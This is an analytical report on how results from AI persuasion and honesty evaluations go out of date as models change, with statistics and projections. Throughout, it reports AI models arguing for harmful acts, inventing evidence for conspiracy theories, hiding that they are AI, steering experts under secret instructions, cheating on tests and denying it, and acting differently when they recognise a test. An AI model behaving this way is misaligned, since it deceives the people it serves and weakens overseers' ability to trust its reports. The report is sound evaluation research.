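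The test has 600 statements in six categories. They range from the claim that cake is better than pie, through conspiracy theories, to calls for acts such as mass murder and human trafficking. Every model argued for the harmless statements. In the most harmful category, GPT-4o tried to argue for the statement in 59 of 100 cases, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in around 30%. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini refused nearly all of these requests.

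GPT-4o's result depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the request. It refused every time they asked it to help carry out the same 100 acts. A safety test that asked only for direct help would have given GPT-4o a perfect score and missed that it would try to persuade someone else to commit the crime.

The judge, GPT-4o, also made mistakes. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages that left out outright refusals, which were too easy to classify. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' majority label 77% of the time on the most harmful topics. Small differences between two models may therefore come from the judge's errors, but errors of that size could not explain the largest changes between releases.

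Some of those changes happened under a single model name. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that when they told Google about their results, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was already more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions than earlier versions they had tested.

The improvement did not carry over to the next generation. In the February 2026 repeat, Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion in about 90% of the most harmful cases, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were near zero. Of the 12 models in the first round, only GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both small and old, had attempted it more often than Gemini 3 Pro.

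Gemini 3 Pro's rate of about 90% came from its low reasoning setting. At the high setting, the rate fell to about 25%. A tester who used only the high setting could have concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was slightly more cautious than its predecessor. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting, so more reasoning does not lower the rate in every model.

The wording of the prompt mattered less. The original prompt told the model that it was taking part in a research study and should persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion in 75% of cases. Model size did not predict willingness either. Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller model, was less willing than Gemini 3 Pro, whereas the Flash models were more willing in the previous series.

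An acceptance rate near zero leaves some room for misuse. If a model accepts none of 100 requests, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3%, and someone who wants a persuasive text can keep trying. The low rates applied only to the most extreme topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to argue for undermining human control of AI, while earlier models refused almost none.

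### Promoting conspiracy theories

In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, before and after talking with a model that argued for or against it. The results are changes in these ratings without a control group for comparison. The researchers left one out because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in control groups.

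Three of the four experiments used GPT-4o. When the researchers told the standard version to promote the theory, it did so in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points. Removing nearly all of OpenAI's safeguards through further training made almost no difference. The retrained version complied equally often and raised belief by 13.6 points, which was not significantly more.

The January 2026 version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues) covered only GPT-4o. A later version added an experiment with 1,272 people and four newer models. The table gives the results for conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote a conspiracy theory.

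| Model | Conversations in which it complied | Change in belief, in points | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

A prediction of GPT-5.2's behaviour based on the GPT-4o results would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Those results were a better guide to the other developers' models, which complied about as often as GPT-4o had.

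GPT-5.2 refused outright in only 15.6% of conversations. In 62.5%, it ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, which is why belief fell. Counting only outright refusals would have missed most of the cases where the model didn't do what the researchers asked.

Claude Opus 4.5 refused nearly all requests to argue for violent crimes, but Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations. Caution should therefore not be treated as a general trait of a developer's models. The two results differ far more in topic than in model version. Conspiracy theories are closer to ordinary political argument, where a refusal is more likely to annoy users with legitimate requests.

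The figures for false claims are harder to compare across generations because the researchers explicitly allowed the newer models to invent evidence. When standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, 22.8% of its claims were false, a far lower rate than for three of the newer models, but the difference may come from the prompt. Claude, the most truthful of the three models that usually complied, also had the largest effect on belief, so inventing more evidence did not obviously make a model more persuasive.

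In the third experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour without changing the model, by telling it to use only accurate arguments. It then complied in 85.2% of conversations and raised belief by an average of 4.55 points. In the other 14.8%, it often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. The average effect when it did comply, e, follows from:

4.55 = 0.852 × e + 0.148 × (−14.4)

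e ≈ 7.8 points

If the model had always complied with the truth instruction, its effect would have fallen from 11.9 points to about 7.8. Conversations in which it failed to comply lowered the effect further, to 4.55. By this calculation, non-compliance accounts for a little under half of the drop and weaker arguments for the rest, although Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to non-compliance.

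The same calculation isn't possible for GPT-5.2 from its average alone. That average, −14.0 points, mostly reflects the conversations in which the model argued against the theory, so it doesn't show how persuasive the model was in the 21.4% of conversations in which it complied.

### Admitting to being an AI

*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the AI Security Institute, tests whether models admit to being an AI when someone asks. The researchers collected 3,152 questions and other replies from 784 people in 49 countries, who imagined conversations in which they weren't sure whether they were talking to a person. They then gave models roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, without telling them whether to reveal that they were AIs.

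When asked directly, 17 text models disclosed that they were AI at rates ranging from 8% to 92%. GPT-4o did so in 13% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 86%. Google's models had some of the lowest rates. Only an explicit admission counted as disclosure, and an evasive answer counted the same as a claim to be human, so GPT-4o didn't necessarily lie in the other 87% of cases.

Newer models didn't always disclose more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed in 92% of cases, compared with 66% for the later Claude Opus 4.6 and 52% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. These models belong to different lines, so the figures can't show whether any one line disclosed less often over time.

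In text conversations, the wording of the question accounted for more of the variation in disclosure (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). If one study asks "Are you a bot?" and a later study asks a newer model something less direct, the wording alone could make disclosure appear to have changed between generations. This problem is harder to notice when a model writes the questions, because they vary much less than questions from people.

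A company that builds a product on a model can also undo the developer's work. According to the institute's summary, also titled *RealityTest*, adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" reduced disclosure by the six best-performing models to between 3% and 27%. "Claude Opus" fell from close to 90% to below 5%. The summary doesn't specify which version of Opus this was, and the starting figure differs from the 66% that the paper gives for Opus 4.6 in its main comparison. It is therefore unclear which figure to use when checking whether a later Opus has improved.

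Honesty about being an AI may not extend to other subjects. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models cheated when the institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A developer could train a model to answer "Are you an AI?" correctly without making it more truthful about its own conduct.

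### Why ability and willingness age differently

The largest changes in willingness are far bigger than the few points that separate most models in persuasion experiments. The table compares older and newer models from the same developer. OpenAI released other models between GPT-4o and the GPT-5 series, so not every row compares consecutive releases.

| Behaviour | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
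| Arguing for clearly harmful acts | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near 0% |
| Arguing for clearly harmful acts | Claude 4 Opus: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near 0% |
| Arguing for clearly harmful acts | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: about 90%, or 25% with high reasoning |
| Promoting a conspiracy theory when told to | GPT-4o: 97% | GPT-5.2: 21.4% |
| Admitting to being an AI | GPT-4o: 13% | GPT-5.1: 86% |

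The ability to deceive changes less abruptly because it draws on skills that developers want for other reasons. Planning ahead, keeping track of what others know and recalling relevant facts help a model write software and answer questions, but they also help it mislead people. Developers have little reason to remove these skills from the next model, so a successor will usually be at least as able to deceive, even if nobody has trained it to do so.

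Willingness depends more on what a developer chooses to train against, so it varies by company and by release. It fell at OpenAI and Anthropic but rose at Google, and an industry average would have hidden both changes. An average for one company can also mislead, since Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash behaved differently.

Publishing a result can make it out of date. If researchers tell a developer that its model will argue for terrorism, the developer has a clear problem to fix and may fix it within weeks. The published rate then describes behaviour the developer has already changed. A finding that a model is good at arguing is much harder to act on, because reducing that ability could also make the model worse at legitimate work.

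A model may be able to do what it refuses to do. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's customisation service, and its refusal rate across the most harmful topics fell from 10–40% to 0–3%. The retraining bypassed the safeguards, and the model could still write the arguments it had refused to write. Costello and colleagues did not retrain GPT-5.2, so it is unknown how well the model would promote a conspiracy theory without its safeguards.

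GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the models most willing to argue for harmful acts in FAR.AI's test. The test did not measure whether their arguments would have convinced anyone, so it does not show that these models are skilled at persuasion.

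## When the tests stop telling models apart

By December 2024, GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview and o1 all scored at about the 80th to 90th percentile of human writing on OpenAI's best-known persuasion test. Researchers often call such clustering "saturation", but the word covers several problems with different remedies.

### Why different models get similar scores

A test can stop telling models apart when their scores bunch at one end of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes one of the company's own refusal tests as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for tracking small improvements. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, as when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored near zero on FAR.AI's most harmful requests. Harder or more varied requests might separate such models.

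A comparison with people can stop being useful well before the score reaches 100%. Once every model beats most of the human writers, the humans' texts no longer help much to rank the models. Researchers then need stronger human opponents, such as the champion debaters of the 2026 contest, or a direct comparison between models.

An attitude scale becomes less sensitive when participants already lean towards the persuader's side. Suppose one model closes 30% of the distance between a person's rating and 100, and a better model closes 40%. Among people who start at 40, the models produce gains of 18 and 24 points. Among people who start at 80, the gains are 6 and 8, so the difference between the models shrinks from 6 points to 2. Researchers can avoid this by having the model argue against each participant's existing view, as Chen and colleagues did in their November round.

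The models may also differ by less than the experiment can detect. If n people talk with each of two models, and their ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the smallest difference that the experiment can reliably detect is about:

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

The 2.8 combines two conventional standards: a 5% risk of a false alarm (1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (0.84). With 1,000 people per model and a standard deviation of 25 points, the result is:

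2.8 × 25 × √(2/1000) ≈ 3.1 points

A test with about 1,000 people per model can detect a difference of about 3 points in persuasion. That is just enough to detect the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, but it is about twice the 1.6 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from ten times as much compute. Detecting 1.6 points would take about 3,800 people per model, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. The AI Security Institute's experiments, with more than 76,000 participants and 19 models, would have had about 4,000 people per model if the researchers had divided them equally.

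Asking people for their views beforehand makes an experiment much more sensitive. If ratings before and after the conversation correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating reduces the standard deviation from 25 to 15, and 1,400 people per model are enough. The experiment that compared the two versions of GPT-4o had standard errors of 0.41 and 0.43 points, so it could reliably detect a difference of about 1.7 points. Few laboratories could afford to run an experiment like that for every release.

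### OpenAI's comparison with Reddit

For its ChangeMyView test, OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the Reddit forum of that name, then had models reply to the same posts. Human raters saw a post with one reply and scored the reply from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 ratings. A model's percentile is the probability that a random reply by the model gets a higher rating than a random human reply, so 50 means parity. OpenAI treated anything above 95 as clearly superhuman.

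At first the test separated models well. The September 2024 version of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* gave GPT-3.5 a score of 50.2, o1-mini 69.5, GPT-4o 78.1 and o1-preview 81.8. In the December 2024 version of the *o1 System Card*, all the models compared scored between 80 and 90. The same was true in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* a month later and its *Deep Research System Card* of 25 February 2025, which covered a tool that searches the web and writes long reports.

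The models may have been about equally good at this task, but the scoring method could also have capped their scores. If 20% of the human replies got the top rating of 5 and a tie counted as half a win, a model whose replies all got a 5 would beat 80% of the human replies and tie with the rest, for a score of 90. It could never reach the 95 that OpenAI regarded as superhuman, however persuasive it was. OpenAI didn't explain in the system cards how it counted ties or how many human replies got a 5, so readers can't calculate the real maximum.

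Older models' scores also changed. GPT-3.5 had roughly matched the human replies in September, but *OpenAI*, a February 2025 Ars Technica article about the tests, put it at the 38th percentile and o1-mini at the 77th, up from 69.5. In December, OpenAI had warned of slight differences because it was using a newer GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview. Neither change explains a 12-point drop for GPT-3.5, so the raters, the posts or the human replies had probably changed too. That drop is more than three times the September gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, so comparing scores from different cards cannot show which model is better.

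A second OpenAI test compared models with each other instead of with humans. People saw two short political messages, one of them by GPT-4o, and chose the more persuasive. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally persuasive, so the test can keep distinguishing models as long as OpenAI replaces the opponent when it becomes too weak. But replacing the opponent changes the meaning of the score. In December, o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and in January it won 53.3%. OpenAI used the latest version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT as the opponent, so the change may reflect a different GPT-4o, a different version of o1 or chance.

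The December figure came from a version of o1 without its final safety training. Because the released version refused to write political persuasion, OpenAI left it out. Safeguards can therefore stop a test from measuring capability even when the test still works.

### Two games against GPT-4o

OpenAI also used two automated games in which GPT-4o played the victim. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model, recording how often GPT-4o paid and how much of the money it gave away. In MakeMeSay, the tested model must get GPT-4o to say a secret word, such as "crate", without saying it first. GPT-4o learns about the game only at the end, and the tested model loses if GPT-4o can then guess the word.

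The table also draws on OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*. The game scores for o3-mini come from a version without its final safety training.

| Model | System card | ChangeMyView percentile | MakeMePay: how often GPT-4o paid | MakeMePay: share of the money | MakeMeSay: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 78.1 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 81.8 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 49.0% |
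| o1 | December 2024 | 80–90 | 27% | 4% | About 20 points above GPT-4o |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 80–90 | 79% | 9% | 73% |
| Deep research | 25 February 2025 | 80–90 | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Not reported | 57% | Below 21% | 72% |

The games had not saturated. With 1,000 conversations per model, MakeMePay can reliably detect differences of about 5 percentage points, and most differences between models were much larger. But the ranking depends on the measure. GPT-4o paid o3-mini more than twice as often as it paid deep research, yet deep research took more than twice as much money. Dividing the share of the money by the share of conversations with a payment gives an average payment of about $11 to o3-mini and $58 to deep research. GPT-4.5 also got many small payments, because its tactic was to ask for only $2 or $3.

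The models rank in yet another order on MakeMeSay. OpenAI suggested in several system cards that more intelligent models do better at this game, but deep research won fewer games than GPT-4o. A newer model can therefore be the best manipulator in one game and among the worst in another.

Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. o1-preview got a payment in 25.8% of conversations before its final safety training and 11.6% afterwards. For o1-mini, the rate fell from 14.8% to 0.7%. OpenAI attributed these drops mainly to refusals.

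GPT-4.5's card appears to be the last to report these tests, so the newest scores would be more than 21 months old. OpenAI wrote in both February cards that it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion, because the influence operations it had found often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. In April 2025 it stopped specifically evaluating persuasive capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The risk ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement.

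### The Zurich experiment on the same forum

The covert University of Zurich experiment placed GPT-4o at the 98th percentile on ChangeMyView, compared with the 78th in OpenAI's test. Linch takes the gap as evidence that laboratory tests don't elicit models' full abilities, but the gap may largely reflect differences in what the two studies measured.

On the forum, the person who wrote the post awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. OpenAI's raters instead judged replies to someone else's opinion, and a reply can impress an outsider without persuading the person it was written for. Readers who believed the Zurich accounts' invented life stories may also have given those accounts' arguments more weight.

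The percentiles also seem to rank different things. OpenAI compared single replies, while Linch describes the Zurich figure as a comparison with the forum's users. Suppose the quality of human replies follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's replies have the same spread but are 1.09 better on average. A random reply by the model will beat a random human reply 78% of the time. Users' averages vary less than single replies, because each user's good and bad replies partly cancel out. If the standard deviation of those averages is 0.5, the model's average is 2.2 standard deviations above the typical user's, between the 98th and 99th percentiles.

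The figures in this example are invented, but they show that one level of skill could produce both results. The Zurich experiment is still the more realistic of the two, since its participants held the opinions being challenged and didn't know they were in a study. It is also harder to repeat. The researchers scrapped it after a backlash, and few ethics committees would now let anyone run it with a newer model.

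### When a model plays the listener

A simulated listener makes a test quick and cheap, but its instructions can largely determine the result. The listener in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (2026) must rate how convinced it is from 1 to 10. It must find at least two flaws in the opponent's argument before considering a concession, and it may concede only at 10, when it has no counter-arguments left. Few people argue like this. If the instructions required one flaw instead of two, a persuader would probably win more often without having improved.

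Kowal and colleagues gave their listener the simpler task of writing as someone who had rated their belief in a statement at a given number from 0 to 100. Their test measured only attempts to persuade, so the listener just had to keep the conversation going plausibly. It would have to do much more in a test of how far a real person's belief would move.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured persuasive success with simulated listeners. They had models such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o try to shift the opinions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that stronger models generally shifted them further. As a check, they asked 45 people to assess 149 transcripts, and these reviewers judged the direction and size of Llama's opinion shifts to be reasonable.

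That shows the listener's behaviour looked sensible, but not that people in its place would have reacted the same way. Cheng and You note that when Anthropic had a model score arguments for persuasiveness in 2024, the scores did not correlate well with people's judgements. Newer models may be better judges, but someone has to check each new one against people's judgements.

Cheng and You also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to persuade the simulated listener, until it did about as well as much larger models. The skill carried over to other simulated listeners, so the small model had learned more than the quirks of one listener. But it may have learned only what works on language models in general, which might not work on people.

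An open model has an advantage as a listener because it can be kept unchanged. Researchers can download Llama 3.1 8B once and use an identical copy for years, whereas the GPT-4o that played the victim in OpenAI's games may have changed between system cards. An unchanging listener helps researchers notice when a new release behaves differently from the last one. However, it cannot reproduce the differences in people's knowledge, trust and patience, or the effects of talking with the same system every day.

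Tests with simulated listeners may also look artificial to the model being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this problem among the limits of its results.

### Realistic tests finish last

Gausen ranks five kinds of test roughly by complexity and cost. From lowest to highest, they are lists of requests that a model should refuse, automated conversations, attacks by expert testers, monitoring of real chat logs, and randomised experiments with people. Chat logs show how a model influences people in ordinary use, but they exist only after its release, they have no control group, and usually only the developer can read them.

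A month-long trial by Gausen's colleagues, led by Hannah Kirk, shows what faster tests can miss. The researchers adjusted AI models' internal activity to vary how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned 3,500 people to the different versions. Emotional conversations lifted people's mood at once but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. Over the month, people wanted the AI's company more while enjoying it less. A one-day study would have found the better mood but missed the growing attachment, so it could have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whether the systems were good for people.

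Researchers can hardly finish trials like this before the next model comes out. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and the one for GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. If researchers had started a month-long trial of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, they would have had less than four weeks to analyse and publish the results before the next model. A two-month follow-up, like the one in the 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs, could not have finished before then.

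The companionship trial may stay useful longer than a test of one product, because the researchers varied a single trait and held the rest of the model constant. If a later chatbot seeks relationships to a similar degree, the findings give some reason to expect users to become similarly attached. Gausen reports that people became most attached to systems that sought relationships moderately, so a developer could not assume that making the next version slightly less relationship-seeking would make it safer.

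### Influence on experts at work

In October 2026, Anthropic published a newer kind of test, which measures an AI system's influence on people who are using it for a task. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 50 people with experience in causal analysis used Claude Code to help decide whether a fictional farming co-operative should expand or end a paid advisory programme. Along the way they made four smaller decisions, such as whether to give every farm equal weight. For each of the five decisions, the researchers flipped a coin and secretly told Claude to favour one option.

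The coin flips take the place of a control group. If Claude had no influence, people's choices would match its advice about half the time, but they matched it 86% of the time. We would expect this result if the advice had settled 72% of the decisions and the other 28% had matched it half the time by chance (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86). People who had already made up their minds switched in 60% of cases when Claude recommended the other option.

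Only 15% of participants named Claude as an influence on their decisions, although 77% repeated its reasoning, sometimes word for word. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence, and none suspected a coin toss. Surveys that ask people whether an AI swayed them would miss most of this effect.

Wright notes that experienced farmers or board members might have resisted more. The participants also had no stake in the outcome, and it is easy to defer to an assistant when both options seem defensible. The study shows how easily advice can settle a judgement call, which is different from persuading someone to give up a view they care about.

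The design is quick to repeat on a new model, but it can reliably tell two models apart only if their scores differ widely. It covers 250 decisions (50 people making five each). Even if these were independent, a comparison of two such studies could reliably detect only differences of at least about 9 percentage points, so a successor would have to score about 95% to stand out. Decisions by the same person probably aren't independent, which would push the threshold even closer to the 100% maximum. More participants would make smaller differences detectable, and harder decisions, on which people have good reasons to disagree with the AI, would leave more room for scores to rise. Wright also doesn't name the version of Claude, which anyone comparing it with a successor would need to know.

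### Whether open-ended games last longer

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso expect their version of Among Us to outlast most benchmarks, which they say "saturate quickly". They argue that players have plenty of room to find better strategies and that the game sets no limit on how sophisticated a deception can be. The Elo ratings they use also have no maximum. As models improve, they become harder opponents for each other, so the test gets harder too.

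This works only if the opponents improve. When an impostor and the crewmates are evenly matched, raising the impostor's chance of winning from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 7 rating points. Raising it from 97% to 98% corresponds to about 72. A small error in measuring the win rate of a nearly unbeatable impostor therefore becomes a large error in its rating. The scale has no upper limit, but it can no longer separate the best players precisely without stronger opponents.

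The game's results suggest that impostors could come to win almost every game, even though the rules set no ceiling. This could happen if frontier models are improving more at deceiving than at detecting deception, because impostors would then improve faster than crewmates with new releases. Researchers could respond by training crewmates specifically to detect lies or by bringing in skilled human players.

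## Estimating what a current model can do from an older result

An old result is out of date when the expected change since the test is larger than the error the user can accept. If a persuasive effect changes by g points a year and the user can accept an error of d points, the result stays usable for d / g years. At 1 point a year, that is three years for someone who can accept an error of 3 points and six months for someone who needs to be within half a point.

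The expected change has to mean the expected size of the change, regardless of direction. If the next update is equally likely to raise the score by 4 points or lower it by 4, the average change is zero, but the old score will still be off by 4 points.

Whether a result is out of date also depends on what the reader needs it for, because some readers care about errors in only one direction. Someone who wants to know whether chatbots persuade better than untrained people can ignore further gains by the chatbots, so for that purpose the 2025 results will go out of date only if models get worse.

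### A projection from training compute

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from the slope that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated across all their models in 2025: 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in frontier language models' training compute at five times a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times. Since log₁₀(5) is about 0.70, a fivefold increase is worth 0.70 of a tenfold one:

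expected yearly gain = 1.59 × 0.70 ≈ 1.1 points

If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 points a year. The lifetime of a result then depends on the user's tolerance:

| Error the user can accept | Expected lifetime | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11 months | 8 to 17 months |
| 2 points | 1.8 years | 1.3 to 2.8 years |
| 3.5 points | 3.2 years | 2.3 to 5 years |

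These lifetimes can be much too long. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points, although OpenAI released them less than eight months apart. By this calculation, compute growth would take more than three years to produce such a change. Someone with a tolerance of 3 points would have expected a result for the August 2024 version to last until the spring of 2027, but it was out of date by March 2025.

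Compute growth may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, and that runs will reach the longest worthwhile duration, about nine months, by around 2027. Without that third, the expected gain would fall from 1.1 to about 0.7 points a year, unless developers compensated with more chips.

### Why the slope is unreliable for developers' own models

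The slope of 1.59 comes largely from open models that the researchers post-trained themselves. Among models post-trained by their developers, the slope was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. At today's compute growth, that is a gain of 0.2 points a year, but the data also fit anything from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 1.3. A user who can accept an error of 1 point might need a new result after nine months, or not for many years.

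A new release may not use more compute than the one before it. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, though it expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more than either. The projection would therefore rank GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 in persuasiveness. It would also rank Grok 4 near the top, since Epoch AI lists its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. But Grok 4 had the lowest overall effect in both rounds of testing by Chen and colleagues.

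The calculation also combines two slightly different measures of compute. Hackenburg and colleagues count only the operations in a model's main training run, before post-training, while Epoch AI's growth rate seems to include post-training. If post-training takes a growing share of the total, then compute for the main training run, which the slope is based on, is growing by less than five times a year.

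### Testing the projection backwards

The third of the 2025 experiments allows a fair check because all its models faced the same issues and prompts. The table starts from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o's score of 8.62 points and adds 1.59 points for each tenfold difference in estimated compute.

| Model | Projected effect | Measured effect | Error in the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 0.7 too low |
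| Grok-3 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 1.3 too high |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 8.6 | 11.8 | 3.1 too low |

The projection's average error is 1.7 points. Assuming that every model would score the same as the old GPT-4o gives an average error of 1.8 points, so the compute figures hardly helped. Even that small improvement is overstated, because the researchers had used these same models to estimate the slope.

Projecting to the 2026 contest with human experts is harder. In that study's first two experiments, AI moved people by an average of 13.9 points, and a typical conversation took place around November 2025. Adding compute growth up to that date underestimates the effect, giving 10.0 points if the projection starts from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 12.5 if it starts from the March 2025 version.

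One obvious reason is the prompt, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues always told the AI to use facts and evidence. In 2025, that instruction had added 2.29 points to the effect of a plain one. With that correction, the projections become 12.3 and 14.8, on either side of the measured 13.9. But the choice of starting version changes the projection by 2.5 points, far more than compute growth does, though the method is supposed to capture that growth.

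The correction is also uncertain. The 2025 scores already include some conversations with the facts-and-evidence prompt, so adding the full 2.29 points probably overcorrects. The prompt also affects models differently. In Chen and colleagues' November round, it raised Grok 4's persuasive effect by 3.3 points but lowered Gemini 3's by 2.3.

The prompt was only one of several differences:

| | Third experiment of 2025 | First two experiments of 2026 |
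|---|---|---|
| Issues | 697 political positions | 10 policies that the debaters chose |
| Instructions to the AI | One of eight approaches, at random | Facts and evidence |
| Control group | No persuasive conversation | Non-political chat with GPT-4o |
| Length of conversation | Average of about 9 minutes across the 2025 experiments | Median of 14 minutes |

The choice of issues could explain the whole discrepancy. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants but 15.2 among those who had initially disagreed with the AI's position. The 5.8-point difference equals about five years of projected gains. A set of policies that more people opposed at the start would therefore produce higher scores even if the models had not improved.

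The 2026 results don't show a steady rise over time either. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues included their third experiment, AI's average effect was about 12.8 points (the canvassers' 6.9 plus AI's lead of 5.9). That experiment took place around April 2026 and probably accounts for most of the conversations with the newest models. The projected rise since November was about half a point, which is too small for these experiments to confirm or rule out.

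The average of 13.9 points combines the effect of the new conditions with the improvement in models. GPT-4o was tested in both years, so its scores could be used to separate the two. The change in its score would measure the effect of the conditions, and the gap between it and the newer models in 2026 would measure the improvement. The researchers have published the data needed for this comparison, but it works only if both years used the same version of GPT-4o.

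### Positive findings, negative findings and refusals

Even without a reliable projection, the type of finding gives some guidance about how an older result applies to current models. A demonstrated ability sets a rough minimum for what the best available models can do. A failure to find an ability tends to go out of date quickly, and one model's refusal rate is a poor guide to the next model's. Each of these rules has exceptions.

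Once a model has moved people by 12 points, anyone can keep using it to get that effect for as long as it is available. Its successors may not do as well. OpenAI's deep research tool, for example, won slightly fewer games of MakeMeSay than the older GPT-4o. Newer models can also be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years later.

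The minimum for the frontier can also disappear if a developer withdraws the model that set it. Models that people have already downloaded provide a firmer minimum, because developers cannot withdraw those copies. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters moved people by about 6 points on its own. It moved them by 9 points when a second model selected its replies, but that result is a less secure minimum because the second model was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI can withdraw.

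A positive finding also sets a minimum only for what the researchers measured. In the first 2025 experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained one month after the conversations with GPT-4o, so an immediate shift of 8 points would have shrunk to about 3.

**Failures to find an ability.** In 2025, Chen, Kalla and others reported that Claude 3.5 was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. By August of that year, newer models had an average effect of 20.3 points on college fees, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the models had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. Chen and colleagues had no working advertisement for that issue, so they took the 9.7-point effect from their earlier study and lowered it to adjust for the change in participants.

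Weak elicitation can make a negative finding wrong from the start. In Gringras and Salahshoor's example from a software benchmark, a cheaper model, missing tools and other shortfalls together reduce performance to about 12% of the frontier level. They warn that the figure is only a rough illustration, because several of these reductions also involve a change of model. Still, finding no ability in the weakest setup would be little evidence about the best one.

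Some negative findings have lasted better. The 24-model study found that short written messages from larger models were only slightly more persuasive than those from smaller ones. The messages moved people by 5.77 points on average. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 6.1 points for a message by GPT-4o and 6.9 for one by GPT-4.5. The participants and issues differed, but there is no sign of a large increase. A negative finding probably lasts longer when the format, or how much people will read, limits the effect than when the model's skill does.

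The reversals at Google and OpenAI are strong evidence that an older model's refusal rate is a poor guide to a newer model's. Refusal rates have been far more stable among recent models asked to argue about ordinary policies. All four models that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 argued as instructed in every conversation. In their November tests, the only exception was one conversation in which Claude discussed both sides.

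Models have not always been this willing. OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1 refused to write political persuasion, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed every time. OpenAI's test used different prompts, so the models may differ less than these results suggest. Knowing that a compliance rate is close to 0% or 100% therefore doesn't help much in predicting how long it will last, because that depends on whether the developer has a reason to change it.

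### A small retest with an anchor

The cheapest useful retest is a small trial that randomly assigns people to the new model or to an anchor model with a published score. The new model's score under the original conditions is then roughly:

anchor's published score + (new model − anchor in the retest)

If the anchor is the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 11.76 points, and the new model scores 2 points higher in the retest, the estimate for the new model is about 13.8. The comparison doesn't need a control group, because researchers would subtract the same control average from both models' results and it would cancel out.

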